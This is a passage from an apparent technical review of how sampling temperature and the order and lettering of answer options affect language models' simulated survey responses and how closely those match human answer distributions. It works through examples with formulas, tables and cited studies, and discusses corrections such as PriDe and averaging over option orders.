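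(0.4 / 0.3)^(1/T) = 2, so T = ln 2's reciprocal × ln(4/3) ≈ 0.42

An evaluator who runs a reasoning model at temperature 0 to find its usual answer may get an answer that the model gives less than half the time at temperature 1. The same can happen with an average over personas. If one persona says yes 90 percent of the time at temperature 1 and two others say yes 40 percent of the time, the average there is 57 percent yes, but near temperature 0 it is 33 percent.

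### Why some models barely respond

The temperature needed for a given split follows from the difference between two logits:

T = (z_A − z_B) / ln(p_A / p_B)

To produce a 70/30 split, a logit gap of 14 requires a temperature of 16.5, which is the gap divided by the log odds of the split (0.847). GPT-4o's larger gap would require a slightly higher temperature. At temperature 2, a gap of 14 shrinks to 7, which reduces the odds from 1.2 million to one to about 1,100 to one. Fifty runs would almost certainly all produce the same answer.

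Even if an interface allowed a temperature of 16.5, the model would rarely give a valid answer. Its vocabulary contains many thousands of irrelevant tokens, and high temperatures make these more likely too. Suppose there are 100,000 of them, each with a logit 30 below that of the most likely token. At temperature 1, their combined probability is about one in 100 million. At 2 it is about 3 percent, and at 16.5 only about one run in 11,000 would return A or B. The risk is much greater for a model that reasons before answering, because it applies to every token the model generates. With a 3 percent risk per token, a text of 200 tokens has only a 0.2 percent chance of containing no irrelevant token.

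An evaluator who can read token probabilities avoids this problem by discarding the irrelevant tokens before applying the temperature formula to the answer options. The evaluator can also use these probabilities to calculate the score at any temperature without new runs.

Brousse and Radpour (2026), in *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models*, found that Llama 3.3 70B's answers were very concentrated. They gave it sentences about people's abilities that contained "even" or "only" and asked it to rate each ability from 1 to 5. People's ratings of the "only" sentences averaged 4.31, but the model answered 5 in all 2,400 runs at temperature 1. On a subset of the sentences, its answers barely changed between temperatures 0 and 2. Brousse and Radpour explain that temperature can only spread out the probabilities a model already has. For example, if another rating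 had a probability of 0.1 percent at temperature 1, it would reach only about 3 percent at temperature 2.

The same temperature can affect models very differently. *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) asked people and models to respond to cue words with the first word that came to mind. People gave an average of 38.4 different answers per cue. At temperature 2, the Mistral model gave 33.8, the Llama model 27.5 and the Qwen model only 2.6.

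Other studies also report small effects. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) compared answers to prompts about Chile, Mexico and the United States at five temperatures from 0.2 to 2.0. It found mostly trivial differences because the ratings clustered on the same values. In *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026), the means and standard deviations of simulated survey indices hardly changed across three temperatures, but the scores of individual simulated respondents changed more. Stable means and standard deviations are therefore weak evidence that each simulated respondent would answer the same way at another temperature.

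### Closer distributions and more failed answers

Pavlovic and Poesio also varied the temperature in their test of gpt-3.5-turbo on offensive and abusive texts, using 101 texts per dataset. The table shows how often all human judges agreed and the average TV between the model's answers and the judges'.

| Dataset | Texts with full human agreement | TV near 0 | TV at 0.8 | TV at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
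| ConvAbuse | 86% | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| HS-Brexit | 69% | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| MD-Agreement | 42% | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.22 |

Pavlovic and Poesio conclude that higher temperatures brought the answers closer to people's. Their results support this where people often disagreed, but the highest temperature made the match worse where people mostly agreed, as one would expect, because extra variety is an error when nearly everyone gives the same answer. But the differences are small, and with ten runs, sampling noise adds more to the distance at high temperatures. When the researchers used token probabilities instead of counting answers, the distances were the same at all three temperatures, which suggests that the interface returned probabilities calculated before temperature was applied.

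*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) compared two models on World Values Survey questions at temperatures between 0.6 and 1.0. One was Phi-3, a small model prompted with personas, and the other was OpinionGPT, which other researchers had fine-tuned on Reddit posts by members of particular groups. The paper's distance measure uses normalised earth mover's distance for ordered scales and TV for other questions. Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 reduced this distance from 0.235 to 0.213 for Phi-3 and from 0.223 to 0.192 for OpinionGPT, and increased the variance of both models' answers.

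Invalid answers also became much more common at higher temperatures, especially from OpinionGPT. Williams and colleagues chose 0.9 as a compromise. Even at that temperature, between 5.5 and 14.4 percent of OpinionGPT's answers were invalid, depending on the group, compared with at most 2.8 percent of people's. If evaluators drop invalid answers, a high-temperature score describes only the runs that produced valid ones.

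Reasoning models show the problem more clearly. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (Kamath, Madathil and colleagues, 2026) asked people and eight reasoning models to rate from 0 to 100 how likely one event was to result from another. It also varied the temperature on 30 of these items. Higher temperatures made the ratings more varied and brought some models' ratings closer to people's, but far fewer runs returned a rating within the limit of 4,224 tokens. As the temperature rose, many runs turned into endless random tokens before the ratings became as varied as people's.

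Truncation can make higher temperatures usable by removing unlikely tokens. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, used language models to repeat nine business experiments on tasks such as ordering stock and setting auction prices. They tested Qwen-32B with 144 combinations of temperature and truncation settings, using nine temperatures from 0.5 to 4.0. The share of simulations they could complete often dropped sharply above a temperature of 1.5, even with three attempts allowed for each answer. Searching for the best settings reduced the Wasserstein distance between the model's answers and people's by 12 to 76 percent, depending on the experiment.

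The best temperature also varied between experiments. Qwen-32B matched a larger model's performance at temperature 3.0 in an experiment on contracts between firms, but it needed 3.5 or 4.0 in one on auctions. Someone simulating a new experiment would not know in advance which temperature to use.

More variety can also weaken the relationships between answers. In *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?*, Lee and Wang (2026) gave each simulated respondent a real person's answers to one psychological questionnaire and had it complete another. They compared the correlation between scores on the two questionnaires with the correlation in the human data. The table shows the average error in this correlation over six pairs of questionnaires.

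| Model | Default temperature | Error at default | Error at default + 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 0.406 | 0.473 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.8 | 0.254 | 0.363 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.8 | 0.228 | 0.314 |

One plausible reason is that temperature adds random variation to each answer separately, whereas a real person's answers vary together. Giving the model better information about the respondent seemed more effective than changing the temperature. On one questionnaire, with temperature held constant, the average entropy of Llama's answers rose from 1.24 bits without a persona to 2.01 bits with a real person's earlier answers in the prompt, close to the human value of 2.20.

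### How temperature moves the average

On an ordered scale, temperature changes the average answer as well as the spread. If the four options in the trust example are numbered 1 to 4, people's average is 1.75. The model's average is 1.26 at temperature 1 and 1.69 at temperature 2, and it approaches 2.5 as the answers become uniform. Raising the temperature helps here because people's average is closer to the middle than the model's, but it would hurt if people's average were further from the middle than the model's.

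Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, propose a correction that changes the spread without moving the average. If r_k is the number assigned to option k, the corrected probability is

q_k ∝ p_k^(1/T) × exp(β r_k)

The second factor shifts probability up or down the scale, and a simple numerical search finds the β that restores the original average.

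In the trust example, this correction undoes almost all the benefit of temperature 2. Restoring the average of 1.26 requires a β of about −0.78, which gives probabilities of 79.5, 15.9, 3.8 and 0.9 percent and a score of 0.71. The model's logits fall by roughly equal steps along the scale, so the factor exp(β r_k) can almost reverse the flattening. Most of the rise from 0.70 to 0.92 therefore came from moving the average towards people's. An evaluator who saw only the score might have concluded that the model's opinions were right and only needed more variety.

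Abels and colleagues tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, on World Values Survey questions in ten countries. Lowering the temperature below 1 increased the error in the average answer for every prompting method they tried. Their correction brought the spread of the answers much closer to people's and, by design, left the error in the average unchanged.

### Fitting the temperature to people's answers

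An evaluator can choose the temperature that brings a model's answers closest to people's. Because this choice uses the human answers that the model is scored against, the evaluator needs separate questions for fitting and scoring. For example, if people split 60 to 40 on a question with two options and the model splits 80 to 20 in the same direction, a temperature of about 3.4 makes the two splits match. If the evaluator fitted a new temperature to each such question, the model would get a perfect score just by favouring the majority answer.

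Using one temperature for many questions leaves much less room for this, but that temperature may still suit some questions badly. Suppose an evaluator fits a temperature of 2.5 on the trust question and applies it to a question on which people split 95 to 5 and the model splits 98 to 2. The model's probabilities become 83 and 17 percent, and its score falls from 0.97 to 0.88. Testing the temperature on new questions reveals such losses.

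Zhang and colleagues chose settings by how closely the results matched the human data, and reported improvements on the same measure. Their results show how much better the match can get when the human answers are known, but probably overstate the improvement for a new experiment. Abels and colleagues used a stricter test, fitting the temperature on all questions except one and applying it to the one left out.

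Even on new questions, a fitted score no longer measures how varied the model's own answers are, because the human data determined much of that variety. It mainly tests whether the model ranks the options correctly and is more certain on questions where people agree more. A useful comparison would be a simple rule fitted to the same data, such as giving the model's top option the average share of people who chose the most popular answer, and dividing the rest equally among the other options.

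A related shortcut is to combine runs from several temperatures. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) drew ten answers at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1 and reported results both pooled and separately for each temperature. In the trust example, this pooling would lower the expected score from 0.70 to about 0.58, because three of the four temperatures make the model more certain. According to the paper, human disagreement comes from differences in perception, culture and context, which temperature does not reproduce.

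#### Learning a correction from many answers

A fitted temperature adjusts every question with the same number. Jiang and Liu (2026) use a more flexible correction. They leave the language model unchanged and train a small separate network to predict people's answers from the model's. Their paper, *LLM human response alignment via multi-sample debiasing*, appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML as *LLM Human Response Alignment*.

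The network predicts the average human answer to a question from a numerical representation of the question's text and 50 answers from GPT-4o, each given with a different persona. The researchers train it on 80 percent of the questions and test it on the rest. Unlike a temperature, the network can learn that the model's most likely answer is wrong. The table shows its average error as a percentage of the answer scale on two survey datasets and on EEDI, a set of school mathematics questions.

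| Input | Twin-2K-500 | OpinionQA | EEDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction, average of the model's answers | 13.7 | 15.5 | 20.6 |
| Question only | 12.6 | 11.7 | 12.8 |
| Question and one model answer | 11.7 | 11.1 | 12.1 |
| Question and average of 50 answers | 10.6 | 8.9 | 10.2 |
| Question and all 50 answers | 6.7 | 7.6 | 8.5 |

Using all 50 answers worked better than using only their average, so their spread seems to contain useful information. Jiang and Liu also prove that an ideal predictor never does worse with the full set than with a summary of it. The largest gain over the average is on Twin-2K-500, but that dataset has only 105 questions, about 21 for each test.

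The network in the second row was trained on human answers to other questions, without GPT-4o's answers. It still achieved about half of the full reduction in error on OpinionQA and nearly two thirds on EEDI.

The effect is even larger when the network predicts the answers of particular people or, for EEDI, of groups of similar students. On EEDI, the error fell from 11.5 to 3.5 percent without any language-model answers, and adding eight of them reduced it only to 3.1. The data for this task were split randomly by respondent-question pair, so the network could have learned from other respondents' answers to the same question. The corrected predictions may be useful, but they reflect the whole system and its human training data much more than the language model's own answers.

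### Which models let users set the temperature

Researchers can no longer run the experiments described above on many leading models of late 2026. OpenAI rejects any request to GPT-6 Astra that sets a temperature, according to LiteLLM, a software library for calling different companies' models.

Anthropic has introduced similar limits. According to AWS's *Claude Fable 5* and *Claude Fable 5.1*, the temperature for both models must be 1.0 or unset. Both models always use reasoning. Their top-p must be about 0.99 or unset, so evaluators can't truncate the distribution much either. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, Claude Sonnet 5 ignores temperature settings, as Claude Opus 4.7 already did.

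| Model | Can users change the temperature? |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning off |
| Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | No, fixed at 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.7 | No |
| Open-weight models on the user's own hardware | Yes |

For Google's models the evidence is older. Kamath and colleagues could still vary the temperature of Gemini 3 in their study from February 2026.

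An unsupported temperature setting can mislead researchers if the interface ignores it instead of returning an error. LiteLLM notes that Claude Fable 5.1 returns an error for any non-default temperature, so the evaluator notices the problem. A request to Claude Sonnet 5 through OpenRouter succeeds, but the setting has no effect. A researcher could request temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1, receive three samples from the same distribution, and conclude that the model's answers are very stable. One way to check is to request temperature 0 for a prompt that normally produces varied text and see whether most of the variation disappears.

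Default temperatures can differ between models, so using them does not make the conditions equal. Two of Lee and Wang's three models had a default of 0.8, and one had a default of 1.0. For the example model, this difference alone would change the score from 0.63 to 0.70. Setting all models to 1 removes that difference, but the word-association results show that the same temperature can produce very different amounts of variety. Default settings are appropriate for learning what users of each model will typically receive. Testing a range of temperatures, or fitting one per model on separate questions, is more informative for comparing how well models could represent people.

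When the temperature is fixed, an evaluator can still flatten the estimated probabilities by raising them to the power 1/T and rescaling. For a model that reasons before answering, this isn't the same as changing the temperature, but it can work as a correction if the evaluator tests it on new questions. An answer that never appeared will keep an estimate of zero however much the evaluator flattens the rest. In the trust example, "not at all" has a 61 percent chance of being absent from 50 runs at temperature 1.

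## Option order and answer letters as causes of a model's choice

A model may pick an option partly because of its place in the list (position bias) or the letter in front of it (letter bias). These biases are hard to tell apart because A normally comes first and D last. When an evaluator reorders the answers but leaves the letters in place, each answer that moves gets both a new position and a new letter.

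Wei, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Selection Biases*, separated the two by changing the order alone, then the letters alone, then both. For the question about trust, this gives four versions:

| Version | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A. A great deal | B. A fair amount | C. Not much | D. Not at all |
| Order changed | D. Not at all | C. Not much | B. A fair amount | A. A great deal |
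| Letters changed | D. A great deal | C. A fair amount | B. Not much | A. Not at all |
| Both changed | A. Not at all | B. Not much | C. A fair amount | D. A great deal |

Suppose that in the invented model, coming first doubles an option's weight and having the letter A multiplies it by 1.5. In the original version, "a great deal" comes first and has the letter A, and its probability is the usual 80 percent.

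| Version | A great deal | A fair amount | Not much | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 15% | 4% | 1% |
| Order changed | 65.6% | 24.6% | 6.6% | 3.3% |
| Letters changed | 72.2% | 20.3% | 5.4% | 2.0% |
| Both changed | 54.8% | 30.8% | 8.2% | 6.2% |

"A fair amount" never benefits from its position or its letter, so it is a useful baseline. In the original version, the model is 5.3 times as likely to choose "a great deal" as "a fair amount". Changing the order divides this ratio by 2, changing the letters divides it by 1.5, and changing both divides it by 3. Without either bias, the model would choose the four options with probabilities of 57.1, 32.1, 8.6 and 2.1 percent.

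### The case for letter bias

In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested 20 models on questions with correct answers. On MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, Meta's llama-30B answered 53.1 percent of the questions correctly with the options in their original order. Its accuracy rose to 68.2 percent when the correct answer was always A and fell to 41.2 percent when it was always D.

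Zheng and colleagues measured the imbalance by calculating a model's recall for each letter. Recall for A, for example, is the share of questions with the correct answer at A that the model gets right. The standard deviation of these recalls, or RStd, is zero when the model does equally well at every letter. Recalls of 70, 60, 60 and 50 percent give an RStd of about 7. Counting how often a model picks each letter would be less reliable, because a test may have more correct answers at some letters than at others.

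The researchers then changed the labels and the prompt to find the cause. These are the results for OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo on MMLU:

| Change | RStd | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 67.2% |
| Letters in random order | 5.1 | 63.9% |
| No letters | 1.0 | 66.7% |
| Numbers 1 to 4 as labels | 3.8 | 65.8% |
| Instruction to avoid bias | 6.1 | 66.3% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 4.5 | 66.8% |

Putting the letters in random order, which breaks the link between letter and position, hardly changed the imbalance, but removing the letters almost eliminated it. Zheng and colleagues concluded that letter bias was the main cause and that position bias was weaker and less regular. The pattern was less clear in some other models. Without letters, llama-30B still had a pronounced imbalance, and in two Llama 2 models the imbalance increased slightly on two of the three tests.

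Removing the letters also changed how the researchers read the answers, and some of the improvement may have come from that change. They had gpt-3.5-turbo write out its chosen option in full, and for open models they compared the probabilities of the full option texts. Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, kept the letters in the prompt and still found less bias when they scored the option texts instead of the letters.

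#### Dividing out the model's preference for letters

Zheng and colleagues also proposed a correction called PriDe. It assumes that the probability of a letter is proportional to the product of two things, the model's general preference for that letter (its prior) and its belief in the answer next to it:

P(letter i) ∝ prior(i) × belief(answer at i)

The evaluator first takes a small sample of the questions, such as 5 percent, and asks each one with its answers in every rotation. A rotation moves the last answer to the front and the others one place along, so over the four rotations of a four-option question, each answer appears once at each letter.

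The next step is to average the logarithm of each letter's probability over the K rotations. Every letter has appeared with every answer, so the answers contribute equally to all the averages. Any remaining difference between the letters comes from the prior:

prior(i) ∝ exp( (1/K) Σ_r log P_r(i) )

Here P_r(i) is the probability of letter i in rotation r. The evaluator averages these priors over the sample and asks each remaining question once. It then divides each letter's probability by its average prior and rescales the results to add up to 1.

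In the trust example, A always comes first under rotation, so it has a combined advantage of 3. Its prior is 50 percent, and the prior of each other letter is 16.7 percent. Dividing 80, 15, 4 and 1 by these priors and rescaling gives 57.1, 32.1, 8.6 and 2.1 percent, which is exactly the distribution without bias. The result is exact only because the invented model has the same preference on every question. PriDe removes the combined effect of letters and places, so it can't show which of them caused the preference.

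### The dispute over letters and places

Alzahrani and colleagues ran a similar shuffling test on 11 open models and found it inconclusive because the change in RStd varied widely between models. They moved each letter together with its answer, while Zheng and colleagues moved only the letters. Both methods break the link between letter and position, so a robust conclusion should hold with either. Alzahrani and colleagues also replaced the letters with rare symbols that have no natural order. Bias persisted and changed unpredictably, whether they shuffled the symbols or the answers.

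Wei and colleagues found stronger evidence for position bias. They reversed the letters, the order or both, and counted how often a model's answer changed. The table gives results for MMLU.

| Model | Letters reversed | Order reversed | Both reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 | 15.9% | 25.6% | 32.1% |
| Gemini Pro | 19.0% | 32.1% | 36.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 24.2% | 31.0% | 28.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | 55.1% | 49.6% | 42.6% |

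Across six tests, option order affected the three commercial models' choices more than answer letters did in 17 of 18 comparisons. Llama 2 showed no consistent pattern. Where reversing both the order and the letters changed fewer answers than reversing only one, as with Llama 2 70B, the two biases probably worked against each other.

Two Llama 2 models behaved in opposite ways on Winogrande, a test with two options per question. The 7B model changed 97 percent of its answers when the order changed but only 4 percent when the letters changed, so it was choosing almost entirely by position. The 13B model changed 4 percent of its answers when the order changed and 89 percent when the letters changed, so it was choosing mostly by letter. Neither model did better than chance on the test, which may explain why such superficial features determined almost all of their answers.

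*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) also disagrees with Zheng and colleagues. It asked three models to pick answers to 400 legal questions without seeing the questions, and found a bias that was "positional first and token-dependent second". The relative strength of the two biases seems to vary with the model and the task, so an evaluator who removes the letters should still check for position bias.

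### Order sensitivity in recent models

In *A, B, C, or Stable?*, Hanna and Feng (2026) measured order sensitivity in four models at temperature 0. They asked 1,140 MMLU questions and 1,172 school science questions from ARC-Challenge, each in every rotation of its answer options, and counted the questions on which a model's choice of answer changed.

| Model | MMLU accuracy | Changed answers, MMLU | RStd, MMLU | Changed answers, ARC |
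|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.8% | 20.3% | 2.0 | 6.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 22.5% | 0.4 | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74.3% | 31.2% | 2.3 | 14.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.1% | 54.7% | 5.6 | 30.0% |

These are small models, and the strongest models of late 2026 may be less sensitive. Some of the changes could also be ordinary variation between runs, although another experiment suggests that this is a minor factor. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), a model compared pairs of items from two political science studies. Reversing the order of a pair changed the choice in 8.8 percent of cases in one study and 8.5 percent in the other, while repeating 493 identical requests changed it in only 1.4 percent. The model favoured the second item in one study and had almost no overall preference for either position in the other, so its bias seems to depend on the question.

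Accuracy is an unreliable guide to how sensitive a model is to option order. Claude Haiku 4.5 was more accurate than GPT-4.1 mini on MMLU but changed its answer slightly more often. Asking Llama to reason first raised its accuracy by 6.5 percentage points without clearly reducing the number of changed answers. When Hanna and Feng had GPT-4.1 mini answer without seeing the options and then match its answer to one of them, the share of changed answers fell by 7.6 points, with no significant change in accuracy.

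In a much larger comparison, Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, did find a close relationship. Over 41 open-weight models and 12 tests, the share of changed answers had a rank correlation of −0.95 with accuracy. The two results are compatible, because weak and strong models can differ greatly in order sensitivity while models of similar accuracy still vary. If a model changes its answer to a question, at least one of its answers must be wrong. With K options and an average accuracy of A over all rotations, this gives

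share of changed answers ≤ K(1 − A)

At 82 percent accuracy and four options, order sensitivity can be at most 72 percent, far above the 20 percent that Hanna and Feng measured for GPT-4.1 mini. A model can also give the same wrong answer in every rotation, which lowers its accuracy without making it more sensitive to order.

Ok and colleagues also show why the overall share of each letter can be misleading. If a model gives the same answer to a question in all four rotations, that answer appears once at each letter, so only questions where the model changes its answer can make the shares uneven. A model that changes its answer on 10 percent of questions and always picks A on those would have an overall share for A of 32.5 percent. A model that changes its answer on 30 percent of questions and picks A half the time on those would have the same share.

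*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) gave models crisis scenarios with five possible actions in random order. In 29,580 runs on scenarios about escalation, Claude picked whichever action was listed first 22.1 percent of the time and the action in each other position between 18.8 and 20.0 percent of the time. Chance can't explain the difference from an even 20 percent over so many runs, but the average bias is small. These averages don't show how many scenarios had an answer that depended on the order, because preferences for different positions in different scenarios can cancel out.

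### Questions without a correct answer

Opinion questions are more exposed to these biases, partly because several options may be nearly tied. On a factual question, knowledge often gives one option a clear lead. Ok and colleagues found that order mainly changed a model's answer when its two leading options had similar probabilities.

Strong models also get most factual questions right whatever the order of the options, which can hide a bias. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites an experiment in which position bias was statistically detectable only when a model's accuracy was between roughly 60 and 95 percent. A good result on an easy knowledge test is therefore weak evidence of how the same model will answer a survey.

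The problem is worse for agreement scores because they depend on the whole distribution. In the trust example, "a great deal" remains the most likely answer in all four versions, so a test that counts changed answers would show no sensitivity. Yet that answer's probability varies from 54.8 to 80 percent. Models that almost always repeat one answer are less affected. If one option leads by 14 logits, doubling another option's weight narrows the gap by only 0.7 logits.

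Shen and colleagues tested these effects on 206 World Values Survey questions with open models of 3 to 72 billion parameters. They reversed the labels, so that "very important" had the letter D instead of A, and separately replaced the letters with other symbols, such as 0 to 3. Accuracy and RStd require correct answers, which survey questions don't have, so they measured how often the most likely answer changed and how far the whole distribution moved. They describe the reversal as a test of position bias, but it also changes the answers' letters, so it can't isolate the effect of position.

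Shen and colleagues measured each model's answers from the probabilities of the answer letters, from the probability of a full answer such as "A. Strongly agree", and from ten texts generated at temperature 1. All three measures were sensitive to the changes, though larger models were more stable. Full-answer probabilities changed least. In the Llama and Qwen models, generated texts were more stable than letter probabilities. With only ten texts per version, some of the apparent change in the generated answers must be sampling noise.

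The choice of which token to count as an answer letter could have an even larger effect. For some models, using the token for the letter without a space before it, instead of the one with a space, could change the most likely answer on more than half of the questions. The researchers included both tokens in their main analysis.

Williams and colleagues found a large effect on World Values Survey questions too. Reversing the answer scale moved the average answer by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.6 of a step on a four-point scale. The models favoured later options. The researchers suggest that the small size of their base model, Phi-3, may be one reason the effect was so large.

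Question design can also bias a score. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, scenarios with two reasonable actions that express opposing values. A model's score is the share of its choices that express one of those values, such as personal autonomy rather than obedience. In 129 of the 141 scenarios that an automatic check could classify, the second option expressed the value that counted towards the score. A model that ignored the content and picked the second option 60 percent of the time would score about 58 percent on these scenarios instead of 50.

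The main experiment always presented the options in the same order. Didenko and colleagues report that a pilot found no substantial order effects, but they have no record of its sample size or which models it covered. They plan to repeat part of the experiment in both orders and check how often each choice changes. They will also check whether models pick the first and second options equally often, as they should if order has no effect and each action appears equally often in both positions.

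### What the remedies cost

The table compares the main remedies for a question with four options. The request counts apply when one request gives the whole distribution, as it does when an evaluator reads token probabilities.

| Remedy | Requests per question | Needs token probabilities? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All orderings | 24 | No | Cost |
| Rotations | 4 | No | Disrupts ordered scales |
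| Original and reversed order | 2 | No | Some position bias remains |
| Removing letters | 1 | Not if the model writes out its answer | Position bias remains |
| Dividing out a prior | About 1.15 | Usually | Assumes a similar bias on all questions |

K options can be ordered in K! ways, which is 24 for four options and 120 for five. Rotating the options takes only K requests and still puts each answer in every position once. PriDe's figure comes from asking 5 percent of the questions four times and the rest once.

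An evaluator who already counts answers over many runs can vary the option order with little extra work, for example by splitting a thousand runs of one question into 250 for each of four rotations. Using the same order throughout would give a more precise estimate for that order but wouldn't reduce its bias. In an earlier experiment that Didenko and colleagues cite, dividing a fixed number of GPT-4 runs between orders raised its agreement with human judges slightly, from 60.9 to 62.5 percent, without adding runs.

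Forward and reverse order are often the most natural choices for an attitude scale, since people can read it from either end. A rotation might start with "not much", continue to "not at all" and then jump to "a great deal". With four options, reversal swaps the first option with the fourth and the second with the third, so it can balance a preference for early options but not a preference for the two ends of the list.

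Ok and colleagues compared reversal with PriDe, using token probabilities for both. For reversal, they multiplied each option's probabilities under the two orders and chose the option with the largest product. This removed about a third of the cases in which rotation changed the answer. PriDe removed almost none, but both methods narrowed the accuracy gap between the best and worst letters for the correct answer. The gap fell from 16.7 percentage points to 8.2 with reversal, 9.6 with PriDe and 5.3 with both. Reversal also made models settle on the same wrong answer more often.

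Removing the answer letters is easy but may not be enough. In *SCOPE*, Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025) tested Claude 3 Haiku on MMLU with and without labels, in fixed and random order. Removing the labels made the model's choices roughly half as uneven across positions and barely changed its accuracy. When they also randomised the order, accuracy fell from 67.6 to 23.8 percent, below the 25 percent expected from guessing. They take this as evidence that the model had relied on shortcuts, but an error in matching its answers to the options seems at least as likely, because either change alone reduced accuracy by no more than three points.

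Current Claude models and GPT-6 Astra don't return token probabilities, so evaluators can't apply PriDe to them directly. Zheng and colleagues had the same problem with gpt-3.5-turbo and estimated its probabilities from 100 sampled answers, which removes most of PriDe's efficiency advantage. PriDe also takes logarithms of the probabilities, so it fails for a letter that never appears in the sample unless the evaluator adds a small probability.

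Jeong and colleagues instead estimate a model's preference for each position by asking it thousands of times to choose between meaningless options and counting its choices. An evaluator can do this once and reuse the result for every question. But the preference may not carry over to real options, especially if the preference depends on the question, as *JEV versus LLMs* found. Varying the order of the real options avoids this problem and works with any model that returns an answer.

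## What averaging over option orders does to the score

To cancel a model's preference for certain places and letters, an evaluator can ask a question in many orders and average the model's probability for each answer. If q_i(o) is the probability of answer i in order o, and there are M orders, the order-averaged distribution is

q̄_i = (1/M) Σ_o q_i(o)

Averaging over option orders can also make a model that ignores the answers look fairly representative. Suppose a model always picks the letter A on the question about trust in an institution. In a fixed order, its score, 1 − TV, equals the share of people who chose the first answer. That is 0.50 if "a great deal" comes first and 0.05 if "not at all" does. Over all 24 orders, each answer comes first equally often, so the model's averaged distribution gives each answer 25 percent and scores 0.70. A model that reads the options and always picks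 "a great deal", the most popular answer, scores only 0.50.

The score depends on whether the evaluator averages the model's distributions or its scores across orders. For the always-A model, averaging the distributions and then scoring the result gives 0.70, while scoring each order separately and then averaging the scores gives 0.25. The first method never gives a lower score than the second, because it lets errors in different orders cancel out. A large difference between the two scores is a sign that the order affects the model's answers. The model that always picks "a great deal" scores 0.50 with both methods.

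Averaging works much better when the bias is moderate. In the previous section's invented model, coming first and having the letter A together tripled an answer's weight. That model scores 0.70 in the original order, but its average over all orders is 54.6, 33.0, 9.8 and 2.6 percent, which scores 0.92. Without any bias, it would give "a great deal" 57.1 percent and score 0.91. Averaging removes most of the bias but leaves the distribution slightly flatter than the unbiased one.

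### Nearly uniform answers to census questions

In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) tested how much of a model's apparent opinion remains after this averaging. They gave 43 models 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey, on subjects such as sex, health insurance, education and income. The models ranged from 110 million to 175 billion parameters and included base models, such as GPT-2 and Llama 3, and instruction-tuned ones, such as GPT-4. The human proportions came from about 3.2 million people, so their sampling error was negligible.

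The researchers first kept the survey's own order and read the probabilities of the answer letters. People's answers are spread much more evenly on some questions than on others. The split between male and female is almost even, while nearly everyone answers no when asked whether they gave birth in the past year. But the entropy of a base model's answers was similar on all the questions and depended mostly on the model's size.

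To find out why, the researchers put the answers in different orders while keeping the letters in alphabetical order. They measured each model's preference for A on a question with k options as

A-bias = P(A) − 1/k

where P(A) is the average probability of the letter A over all the orders. A model without this bias scores 0. With four options, a model that always picks A scores 0.75 and one that never does scores −0.25. All the models had a substantial bias, and it was strongest in those with a few billion parameters or fewer. Instruction-tuned models had about as much of it as base models. Since A always came first, this measure combines letter and position bias. A further experiment that also shuffled the letters found both, with letter bias more common.

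After averaging over orders, the base models' answers were close to uniform on every question, regardless of model size. This seems to have two causes. Many small models put most of their probability on one letter, so their answers evened out only when averaged. The larger base models often gave nearly uniform answers even in the survey's own order.

Instruction-tuned models' answers varied more from question to question but were still generally more evenly spread than people's. Instruction tuning clearly brought answers closer to the census only in the larger models. GPT-4 came closest, but its answers were closer to the census than to a uniform distribution on only 6 of the 25 questions.

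These questions ask about "this person" without describing anyone, so spreading the probability evenly could be a reasonable response to missing information. But adding that the question came from the American Community Survey, or telling the model to answer as if it lived in a US household, gave very similar results in the open models. The score also depends on the distance measure. The researchers used Kullback-Leibler divergence from the model to people, which heavily penalises a model for giving probability to answers that people rarely choose.

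Shuffling didn't make complete questionnaires realistic either. Models filled in the whole survey one question at a time, with their earlier answers in the prompt. With or without shuffling, a classifier could distinguish the results from real census records with over 90 percent accuracy. For equal numbers of real and generated records, the best possible accuracy is (1 + TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions, so that distance was at least 0.8.

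### Which groups a uniform model seems to represent

A model with uniform answers still gets different scores for different groups of people. If P is a group's distribution over K options and U is the uniform distribution, then

KL(P‖U) = log2 K − H(P)

The divergence depends only on the entropy of the group's answers, so the model seems to best represent whichever group is most evenly divided. Other measures behave similarly. The table shows 1 − TV for three invented groups on the trust question, with answers ordered from "a great deal" to "not at all".

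| Group's answers | Uniform model | Model that always picks "a great deal" |
|---|---|---|
| 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% | 0.80 | 0.10 |
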